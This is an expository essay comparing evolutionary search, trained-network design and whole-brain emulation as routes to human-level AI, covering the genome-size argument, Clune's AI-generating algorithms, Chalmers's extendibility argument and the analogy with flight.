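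Hintze seems to favour the Darwinian reading, since he counts DeepMind's Go program as engineering even though training set most of its parameters. According to Robohub's *Arend Hintze*, his lab uses evolution because conventional software design can go only as far as our understanding of the human brain, and the lab doesn't want to wait for neuroscience, but training doesn't have to wait for it either. In 2016 he concluded only that people "might" need to include the evolutionary process, and *Evolution is at work in computers as well as life sciences* (Hintze, 2018) says only that AI research has a lot to learn from nature.

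### Complexity, separable parts and unspoken skill

Hillis's belief that a mind is too complex to engineer came from building the Connection Machine, a computer with 64,000 processors. He says that even its designers didn't really understand how its few hundred billion active parts interacted, yet his team built it. Engineers can evidently make something whose overall behaviour they don't understand, as long as they know what the parts should be and how to connect them, but nobody knew what the parts should be for intelligence.

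Hintze similarly argues that the goal is poorly defined. Engineers can test whether a bridge carries a 120-ton truck, but they have no such test for "cognitive abilities comparable to that of a human". But artificial evolution has the same problem, because it has to score its candidates. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman imagine trying to evolve human intelligence by giving bacteria IQ tests. None would score anything, so selection couldn't favor any of them over the others. Natural selection avoided this problem because intelligence was never its target. Engineers can avoid it by choosing an easier target, such as predicting text, that happens to reward many other abilities.

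Hillis also argued that engineers need separable parts. They would divide a mind into a vision box, a grammar box and so on, agree on how the boxes should communicate, and give each to a different team. He thought the brain isn't that neatly partitioned. In MIT Technology Review, Jurvetson adds that engineers can't easily divide an evolved system into subsystems afterwards, or move one from one evolved system to another.

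Hillis later gave a reason to doubt that evolved systems lack separable parts. In Web of Stories' *Nature*, recorded in October 2016, he suggests that nature works "much more like an engineer", with modules that change quickly inside while the interfaces between them change slowly. Otherwise, he thinks, evolution would have had too many combinations of genes to try. Suppose an organism has ten parts, each of which could take ten forms. There are ten billion combinations to test if every part affects every other, but only 100 forms to test if the parts work independently. Hillis treats this problem as a gap in standard evolutionary theory. That is disputable, because selection can build on partial successes without testing every combination. But if he is right about modules, the brain may have more separable parts than he assumed in 1995.

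Even if the brain has no such parts, engineers may not need them. The team that builds a language model divides up the work of collecting data, writing training code and running the chips. Nobody has to decide in advance which part of the finished network will handle grammar.

A third argument is that people can't put much of their skill into words. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador quotes Moravec's view that reasoning is "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and depends on far older, mostly unconscious knowledge of how to see and move. Zador argues that animals inherit much of this knowledge. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse reared by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents. The mouse can't describe the rules it follows. Like Dreyfus's account of expertise, this is a strong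 objection to handwritten rules, but a network can use examples to learn a skill that nobody has explained.

### Who designs a search, and what training is

Hillis said of his evolved sorting programs, "I defined what I wanted to accomplish, not how to accomplish it". But he also chose which instructions the programs could contain, how they reproduced and how he scored them. Anyone who sets up a search has designed the search, though not necessarily its result. Similarly, a dog breeder strongly influences later generations by choosing which puppies to breed from, but we wouldn't normally say that she designed the dogs' organs.

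Training is hard to place because it shares some features with programming and others with evolution:

| Process | Where changes come from | What decides which changes stay | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | a programmer's ideas | the programmer's judgement and tests | the rules themselves |
| Gradient descent | the calculated effect of each parameter on the error | the same calculation | the architecture, objective and data |
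| Evolutionary algorithm | usually random mutation and recombination | the candidates' scores | the form of the candidates and the scoring |
| Natural selection | random mutation and recombination | survival and reproduction | nothing |

Jurvetson lists neural network training among the methods that biological evolution inspired. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as "supervised learning". An animal starts life with wiring that evolution has shaped, whereas an untrained network has to acquire both what evolution would have given it and what an animal would learn in its lifetime. The Conversation's *Intelligent design without a creator?* (2016) uses a formal link between learning and evolution to argue that evolution is smarter than people usually think.

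Steve Byrnes rejects the comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He compares the genome to the code that engineers write, a person's lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult's thinking to the trained network. The engineers then take the place of evolution. He expects them to keep that role because automated design works best for algorithms that are "horrifically complicated" but take little computation to run, such as image classifiers, which a computer can test millions of times. A learning algorithm, by contrast, rests on a few general principles but may take weeks to run on a large cluster of computers.

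AutoML-Zero rediscovered gradient descent, which shows that a search can find a learning algorithm. But its programs were tiny and quick to test, so it is only a weak counterexample. Byrnes also argues that a finished AGI would have to keep learning as it worked, as people do, and he doubts that the learning a language model does within a single answer would be enough.

Training counts as design in this report, but the argument doesn't depend on the label. If a trained network reached human level, people would have built a human-level machine without writing it by hand and without Darwinian selection. Someone who calls training a kind of evolution could still say that the machine had evolved, but could no longer use the claim as a reason to prefer evolutionary algorithms to gradient descent.

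### Rebuilding what evolution made

Even if intelligence has to evolve the first time, people might later understand it well enough to build it another way. Byrnes points out that engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied animals and aerodynamics instead of breeding thousands of generations of candidate bodies. In AI, Fukushima borrowed the arrangement of cells in the visual cortex without repeating the evolution of the eye.

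Hillis is less hopeful about understanding. In Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, also from 2016, he says that scientists know how every neuron in the worm *C. elegans* is connected and still can't explain how its nervous system works. He doesn't expect a complete map of the human brain to explain how it works either. People understand things by turning them into stories of cause and effect, and he thinks some systems may be too complicated for that. The worm is a doubtful example, because researchers have lacked both a theory and measurements of what most of its connections do.

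Zador thinks people could rebuild intelligence only by staying close to the brain's principles. He argues that what people call general intelligence is as specialised as a bird's abilities. A plane flies faster and further than a bird but can't dive into the water to catch a fish. In 2019 he wrote that artificial networks couldn't approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. Language models have since passed that level in many tests of language and reasoning, with an architecture that owes little to the brain. That weakens his argument, though it could still hold for physical skills.

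### The genome argument

A designer who had to specify every connection in a brain would face a hopeless task, but the human genome doesn't specify them either. It has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries two bits:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 million bytes

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues from the size of the genome that the brain's design is simpler than many people think. By his calculation, which Myers reports in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, removing repetition from the genome leaves about 50 million bytes, and the half that concerns the brain amounts to about a million lines of code. An earlier version in Edge's *One Half an Argument* puts the whole genome at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. People already write programs of this size, so if the estimate is right, the inherited design isn't too long for people to write.

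By Zador's figures, the genome is far too small to list every connection in the human brain. Picking out one of 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a list of the targets of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The same kind of list for the worm, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, would need only about 58,000 bits, or 7 kilobytes. A large brain has to grow by rules that apply to many cells at once. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire a grid of any size.

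The biologist PZ Myers replied that the brain's design isn't in the genome. He describes the genome as a collection of molecular tools with some conditional logic, which cells use as they respond to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that by his reckoning would get about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's program. Researchers couldn't deduce what RHEB does from its sequence and had to find out by experiment how it acts on other proteins.

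*The Genomic Code* (2024) explains that "blueprint" is the wrong word for the genome because each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, while the genome and the body don't match up this way. "Program" can mislead too, because it suggests that each element of the genome corresponds to a step in development. The paper proposes instead that the genome works like a generative model, a compressed description from which a system can produce new examples of a type. The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger stresses how long the process is. In a passage quoted in TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021), he says that active genes make products that change which genes become active next. The only way to get the result is to go through every step. According to Princeton University Press' *The Self-Assembling Brain*, he thinks artificial networks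 must also unfold their information through a process that takes time and energy.

Kurzweil answered that he had offered the figure as evidence of how complex the brain is, not as a method for building one. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, objected that the number of transistors in a processor doesn't limit the complexity of the software that runs on it.

Myers is right that 25 million bytes is not a complete program for a brain, because the genome produces nothing without a living cell, a body and an environment. But a brain gets much of its content from experience, just as a processor gets its software from outside, and a learning machine can have experience too. The basic machinery of the cell is much the same in mice and people, so it probably isn't what makes people more intelligent.

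The learned part may also be smaller than it seems. Hillis (1988), in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior*, used memory experiments to argue that people store well under 100 bits a second. At that rate, someone who learned for 16 hours a day and forgot nothing would have stored less than 50 billion bits by age twenty. His best guess was that an intelligent machine would need about 10⁹ bits, give or take a factor of a hundred, assuming people don't store most of what they see.

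A short description can still be extremely hard to find. A program of 25 million bytes is one of 2^200,000,000 possible programs of that length, almost all of them useless. Natural selection produced the human genome only after an enormous number of trials. The genome argument therefore weakens the claim that the specification is too large for people to write, but it doesn't show that people could discover what to write without a search.

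Zador thinks the genome's small size, which he calls a "genomic bottleneck", might even help. Since the genome can't store a separate solution for every task, it favours general wiring rules that work in many situations. The visual and auditory parts of the cortex, for example, have similar wiring. Evolution could have produced a larger genome, since one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than ours. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a paper from Zador's group, describes a way to compress a network's connections into a much smaller artificial genome. Decoding this genome gives a new network that performs well before any further training. Engineers can use this method to give a network something like innate ability without evolving a population of animals.

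### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

The computer scientist Jeff Clune makes the most developed modern case for search over manual design. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) describes the usual "manual" approach as having two phases. Researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence, such as attention or ways to keep a network from forgetting old tasks, and then combine them. He lists dozens of candidates. Testing each block alone isn't enough, because it may work well with some blocks and badly with others. Fifty optional blocks would give 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations, even before anyone adjusted the settings. Notable efforts by then had combined about six to thirteen blocks. Clune thought the whole manual effort might need something like the Apollo programme.

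He proposes an algorithm that would learn how to produce general AI. It has three "pillars":

1. It searches for network architectures.
2. It searches for learning algorithms. For example, an outer process can adjust a network over many tasks until the network learns new tasks quickly by itself.
3. It generates the environments in which its agents learn, in a suitable order.

Clune considers the last of these the hardest and least studied. An agent that plays Go against itself may become superb at Go, but it will never learn to drive or write poetry, because nothing in its environment requires either skill.

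Two of his reasons for expecting this approach to win resemble Sutton's: learned systems tend to replace handmade ones, and search can use extra computing power as soon as it becomes available. He also calls his approach the only one "that we are certain can work", because Darwinian evolution produced the human mind. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because evolution had far more computation than people could put into any search, and it may also have succeeded by luck.

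Clune argues for automating as much of the design as possible, but he doesn't say that intelligence can't be designed. He allows that the manual path could succeed first, and says he has "high uncertainty" about his prediction that search will. His approach also doesn't require Darwinian selection, since the outer process can use gradients.

Since 2019, training has taken over more of the work, as he expected. But engineers built the leading systems by enlarging the transformer, an architecture that people designed, and training it on text that people wrote. The systems didn't come from an algorithm that started from scratch, or from an Apollo-sized effort to join hundreds of separate blocks.

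In May 2026 Clune announced that he had co-founded a company, Recursive, to create AI that experiments on how to improve itself. He cited his 2019 paper and said this would likely be the fastest path. His list of *Press Coverage* includes a New York Times article about a $4 billion effort to build self-improving AI. He now has a business interest in his prediction, which is a reason to treat it with some caution. He says in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that he expects someone to invent such systems one way or another. The starting point has also changed, since the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune helped to create, began with a language model that already contained much human knowledge.

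Others have combined his idea with reverse engineering. A project that Cognizant describes uses the mouse connectome to guide the search for rules that could grow a brain. The researchers trained a model to reproduce the paths of the mouse's nerve fibres and compared the model's internal workings with gene activity in the same places.

### The cost of not understanding the result

People who evolve a mind may not know how it works, just as Hillis couldn't explain his evolved sorting programs. Jurvetson expects an evolved AI to be an "alien intelligence" that might be as hard to explain as the human brain. Clune agrees that his approach would probably produce a machine whose workings nobody understands. He hopes it would produce many different minds, and that comparing them would show which features are necessary for intelligence and which are accidents.

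Gradient descent has the same drawback. Hillis noted in 2016 that researchers knew in principle how neural networks recognise objects, but would struggle to explain how a network recognised any particular one. The difficulty comes from letting any kind of search settle the details. Researchers have some advantages over neuroscientists because they can record everything that happens in a program and run it again. But Jonas and Kording had a complete record of a microprocessor's activity, and their methods still didn't explain how it worked.

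Hillis didn't think this should stop people from using evolved programs. Passengers already trust human pilots, whose brains also evolved and whom nobody fully understands, and he said he had less confidence in the aeroplane, which engineers had designed precisely. But passengers don't rely only on a pilot's test results, because pilots share a biology and a way of life with their passengers, and airlines have watched many thousands of them fly. A newly evolved program might do as well as a pilot in every test and then fail in a way that no person would. This hardly matters for a sorting network, because Hillis could check every case, but nobody can check every situation that a human-level machine might meet.

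## How the three routes compare

The three routes to a human-level machine differ in what the makers would need to know before they start and how much they would know when they finish. In the table below, whole-brain emulation represents reverse engineering, and trained networks represent design.

| | Emulating a brain | Designing and training a network | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must understand first | how neurons and synapses behave and change, but not how they add up to intelligence | a suitable architecture, objective and training method | how to score candidates so that small steps lead towards intelligence |
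| Data needed | a human connectome, plus experiments that show what its cells do | huge collections of text, plus tasks that a computer can score | a long series of tests or environments |
| Computing | 10¹⁸–10²⁵ FLOPS to run in real time, at the levels of detail most experts favoured | about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4; nobody knows how much human level needs | about 10⁴¹ FLOP or more to repeat natural selection; perhaps far less with a better method |
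| Results by 2026 | models that predict some of a fly's behaviour, but no complete emulation of any animal | new proofs, large software projects and success at unfamiliar games, but weak continual learning | sorting networks, an antenna and small learning programs; more when a language model proposes the changes |
| Sign of success | it matches the original brain's activity and typical behaviour, even in new situations | it does as well as people on tasks absent from its training | it does as well as people on tasks that did not count towards its score |
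| How well the makers would understand it | they would know the parts and recognise the behaviour, but might not know how one produces the other | they would know the architecture and training, but not what most parameters do | they would know the scoring, but perhaps neither the structure nor how it works |

The computing figures are hard to compare because the one for emulation is in operations per second and the others are total operations. The operations used to train Grok 4 would be enough to run a human brain model made of simple spiking neurons for about 16 years, a model of the electrical activity inside each neuron for 14 hours, or a model that includes cell chemistry for 50 seconds.

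Bostrom's article *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, September 2014) compares how much understanding each route requires. He thought people who derived an intelligent program from first principles would have to understand it deeply, just as a student who works out the answers to an exam usually understands more than one who copies from a classmate. People who borrowed ideas from the brain or relied on evolutionary search could succeed with less understanding.

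Training doesn't fit neatly into his scheme. Engineers took the artificial neuron from biology, but they adjust its connections using calculus and enormous amounts of computation, and they only partly understand the resulting system. One explanation is that computing power can substitute for understanding. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, people with more hardware can reach the same performance with worse algorithms.

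Emulation has the advantage that researchers can test the model against a real brain, but they may get little useful feedback until most of the model is right. If a simulated cortex falls into something like a seizure, they know something is wrong but not which of its billions of settings to change. A half-trained language model, by contrast, already writes rough sentences, and gradient descent shows how to adjust every parameter.

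### Extendible methods

Reaching human level by one route might make it easy to go further, while reaching it by another might not. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it and so produce more intelligent systems. He uses the idea to argue that machines would overtake the most intelligent person within decades of reaching human level:

1. If there is human-level AI, an extendible method will produce it.
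2. If an extendible method produces it, people will soon be able to extend the method.
3. Extending the method will produce AI that is more intelligent than any person.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, such AI will follow soon after human-level AI.

The claims about what happens once people have an extendible method follow almost directly from the definition of "extendible", so the argument depends on whether the first successful method will be extendible. Chalmers points out that biological reproduction isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children.

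Emulation has a similar limit. If an emulation already remembers and reasons as well as the woman whose brain it copies, correcting its remaining errors would make it more like her, but not more intelligent than she is. Running it faster wouldn't make it more intelligent in Chalmers's sense either, because he treats speed and intelligence as separate. At a thousand times normal speed, it could do a year's thinking in under nine hours, but it might still not understand a proof that she could never have understood.

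To make the emulation more intelligent, engineers would have to change how it works. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects people to understand complex brains so poorly that they could make only a limited set of useful tweaks. *Superintelligence 27* adds that a modified emulation would be harder to predict, so people would lose some of the advantage of starting with a familiar kind of mind. Chalmers is more optimistic. He thinks that experiments on emulations, or large groups of fast emulations working together, could help people find an extendible method.

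He expects the other routes to be extendible from the start. Programmers can improve almost any program, and they can also improve a learning algorithm, train for longer or refine an evolutionary search. This is plausible, but it depends on the objective. A network that learns only to imitate human writing might level off near the standard of the best writers it imitates. Reinforcement learning has no such limit built in, because it rewards results, and programs that learned Go by playing against themselves far surpassed the best human players. Evolutionary search could also continue past human level if engineers had tests on which better candidates kept scoring higher.

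Two possible obstacles to greater-than-human intelligence wouldn't prevent a machine from reaching human level: people may already be as intelligent as any system can be, or there may be no easy path from minds like theirs to better ones. Chalmers finds neither idea very plausible but doesn't rule either out.

Extendibility may also affect how much warning people get. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the routes, Katja Grace (2014) argued that technology usually improves gradually but that emulation might arrive abruptly, because people would be "stealing" a design instead of working it out. She compared this to trying to reach an advanced civilisation's nanotechnology behind a lock. Years of progress in picking locks would produce no nanotechnology until the day the lock opened.

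### Birds and aircraft

Moravec used birds to show that physics permits heavier-than-air flight. People also use aircraft to argue that an intelligent machine needn't resemble a brain. In his essay for Asimov Press, for example, Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame instead of feathers and muscles.

The comparison works well for flight because birds and aircraft obey the same equation. A wing produces a lift of

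L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the wing's speed through it, S is the wing's area, and C is a number that depends mainly on its shape and angle. Nothing in the equation refers to feathers or flapping. An engineer who doubles the speed can get the same lift from a quarter of the wing area, so a powerful engine makes designs possible that no bird's muscles could keep in the air. A bird's wing also has to produce thrust. In 1799 George Cayley proposed leaving the wing fixed and producing thrust with a separate device, which is how most aircraft still work.

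Engineers did learn from birds, however. Wilbur Wright noticed that buzzards regain their balance by twisting their wingtips, and he and his brother Orville built a similar mechanism into their gliders. The history of flight therefore supports borrowing selected principles from nature at least as much as it supports ignoring nature.

The comparison with flight is a weaker guide to intelligence, because nobody has an equation for intelligence that engineers can use as aircraft designers use the lift equation. Hutter and Legg's definition covers any agent, but an engineer can't use it to work out how large a network to build or which features of the brain to leave out. Some features may be dispensable, like feathers, and others essential, like the shape of the wing. Engineers have found out mostly by building systems and testing them, which has worked better than many people expected.

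Flight is also a narrower goal than human-level intelligence. An aircraft only has to stay up under control, but a human-level machine has to match people at virtually all cognitive tasks. An airliner would fail a similarly demanding test of "bird-level flight" because, to use Zador's example, it can't dive for fish. So the flight analogy is good evidence that a different mechanism can match or surpass nature at a particular task, but much weaker evidence that one such mechanism will cover every task.

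Flight is also an easy example to choose because engineers succeeded at it. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion can release energy steadily for billions of years, and researchers have tried to build fusion power stations since the 1950s, but none yet supplies electricity commercially. The Sun's enormous mass holds its fuel together, so engineers have had to look for another way to confine theirs. People could not have learned from birds or the Sun how long either project would take.

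### How the rankings have changed

In 2014 Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that several paths should eventually lead to human-level machine intelligence, but that nobody knew which would succeed first. He preferred the mathematical approach for its safety, but did not claim it would be first. Emulation seemed the most predictable route. He wrote that it would need very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough". *SRG 4*, from the same reading group, reports that he thought emulation was likely to succeed after enough gradual progress, while the path to other kinds of AI was less clear and might include sudden jumps.

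Even so, he had a reason to doubt that emulation would come first. Researchers would probably be able to make a crude, distorted copy of a particular person long before they could make a faithful one. Before even that, they would probably have learned enough about the brain to build what he called neuromorphic AI, which borrows elements from biology without being biologically realistic.

Researchers at the time disagreed sharply about emulation. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked several groups which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let them choose more than one. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, 46 per cent of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence chose emulation, but none of the respondents among the 100 most cited AI researchers did. The groups gave similar answers about the other approaches.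 Conference participants may have known more about emulation, or they may have attended because they already favoured ambitious ideas, so the survey doesn't show which group was the better judge.

Hanson made the strongest case for emulation. In an interview for Scientific American (Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*), he compared it to moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer could study the program and try to write a replacement, or could write software that makes the new computer behave like the old one and then run the program without understanding it. To do the same for a brain, engineers would need cheap computers, detailed scans and a model of how each type of cell processes signals. Hanson thought all three would probably be good enough within about a century.

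He also had to explain why AI built in other ways wouldn't arrive sooner. In *The Age of Em*, he extrapolated from the rate of progress in AI and concluded that such systems would be less than halfway to human level when the first emulations appeared. That rate has since changed a great deal. By 2026, trained systems could prove new theorems and complete some large software projects, while nobody had fully emulated even a worm. Hanson's prediction hasn't failed, since no emulations have arrived, but it now looks unlikely to come true. He told Horgan that he was exploring a scenario that might never happen, and that a scenario with even a one per cent chance deserved a book.

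Schons began studying emulation mainly as a way to make advanced AI safer, hoping that models built from human thought and behaviour would be more likely to share human values. He writes that he is now less certain of this because AI is developing so quickly. He still expects emulations to be useful for studying the brain and for trying out some experiments on a computer first, for example in mental health research.

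There are also practical reasons to expect emulation to come too late to affect the arrival of advanced AI. AI could take over much of the tracing and modelling, but people or robots would still have to slice and photograph the tissue, and observe living cells for hours or days to learn how synapses change. Since scanning destroys the brain, a team that failed to record something important could not go back for it. A careful team would therefore practise on whole mouse brains first, which would take more time.

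The first emulations would probably also be expensive to run. If a human brain model needs 3,500 to 10,000 large AI chips for its memory alone, and each chip costs $2 an hour, an hour of thought in real time costs $7,000 to $20,000. For work that a professional does for $100 an hour, the Forecasting Research Institute's price cap would be $500 an hour, which the emulation would exceed. Better hardware and simpler neuron models would lower the price, but perhaps not fast enough to compete with trained systems, which are also improving.

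Emulation could still come first if training stalled for several decades, or if governments banned other kinds of advanced AI for long enough. Its disadvantage is mostly timing and cost, so its low ranking in 2026 is not evidence that it can't be done.

### How the routes depend on one another

*SRG 4* reports Bostrom's view that having many possible paths should make people more confident of getting there eventually. A commenter on the same page objected that there aren't really many paths and that they aren't independent. The difference can be large. Suppose that each of three routes has a 40 per cent chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

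1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78 per cent.

If all three depend on solving the same problem, it is still only 40 per cent.

All three routes need powerful computers and people willing to pay for the work. As usually proposed, they also assume that a digital computer can do what matters in a brain. A war or a worldwide ban could stop all three.

The routes also help each other. Machine learning speeds up the tracing of neurons, and language models now suggest changes for evolutionary search to test. Such help makes the route that receives it more likely to succeed. But if brain emulation becomes feasible only after trained AI has reached human level and taken over the research, it doesn't raise the chance that at least one route succeeds, because trained AI will already have done so.

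Knowledge of the brain may help design in return. In Grace's discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that people could learn from the brain without copying it in detail. Partial understanding could make emulations more efficient, reproduce particular human abilities or suggest principles for other AI. He concluded that emulation in the strict sense was somewhat unlikely, because progress towards it would probably speed up other kinds of AI. He thought emulation could still cause a huge jump if scanning and computing advanced while understanding of the brain remained poor.

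Bostrom regarded the spillover as a danger. *Superintelligence 27* explains that he worried a project to emulate people, whose values are at least familiar, might instead produce neuromorphic AI that its makers didn't understand. Little of the progress in trained systems since then has come from brain mapping, so AI has so far influenced neuroscience more than the reverse.

### What the failure of one route would imply

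Chalmers observes that pioneers of direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all made optimistic predictions that failed, although many of these predictions were not obviously unreasonable at the time. He thinks these failures should lead us to "reassess our prior beliefs in significant ways". How much a failure on one route should change expectations about the others depends on what caused it.

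If researchers never emulate a human brain because they can't record enough of its activity, that will reveal little about design or evolution, which don't need the recordings. It would be far more worrying if they measured everything that known physics and biology suggested was relevant, modelled a small animal's brain and still couldn't reproduce the animal's behaviour. After ruling out ordinary mistakes, they would have to consider whether the brain uses a process that computers can't imitate. That would also make it less likely that a trained or evolved program could match a person, although such a program might still do the same tasks in another way. No experiment has come close to this result, even for the worm.

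A failure of training would be harder to interpret. Suppose engineers spend another twenty years enlarging and adjusting networks, and the networks still can't learn a job over several months as a new employee does. The brain might use a learning rule nobody has thought of, which would make reverse engineering more attractive. Or people might have chosen the wrong tasks or architecture, which would be a reason to let an evolutionary search vary them. In either case, the brain would still be an example of human-level intelligence, but the failure could slow both alternatives, since each now relies on trained models.

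Failure would be least surprising for evolutionary search, given the amount of computation it needs and the lack of a suitable series of tests. If a search that started from random programs failed even with vastly more computation, that would be some evidence that human evolution needed luck. This would matter less to designers who start with human text, or to people emulating a human brain.

Cyc is an example of one approach falling short while another advanced. Its handwritten rules did not produce the system Lenat had hoped for, but trained language models later answered many of the everyday questions that had motivated the project. Before those models existed, some people might reasonably have concluded from Cyc that machines could not acquire common sense.
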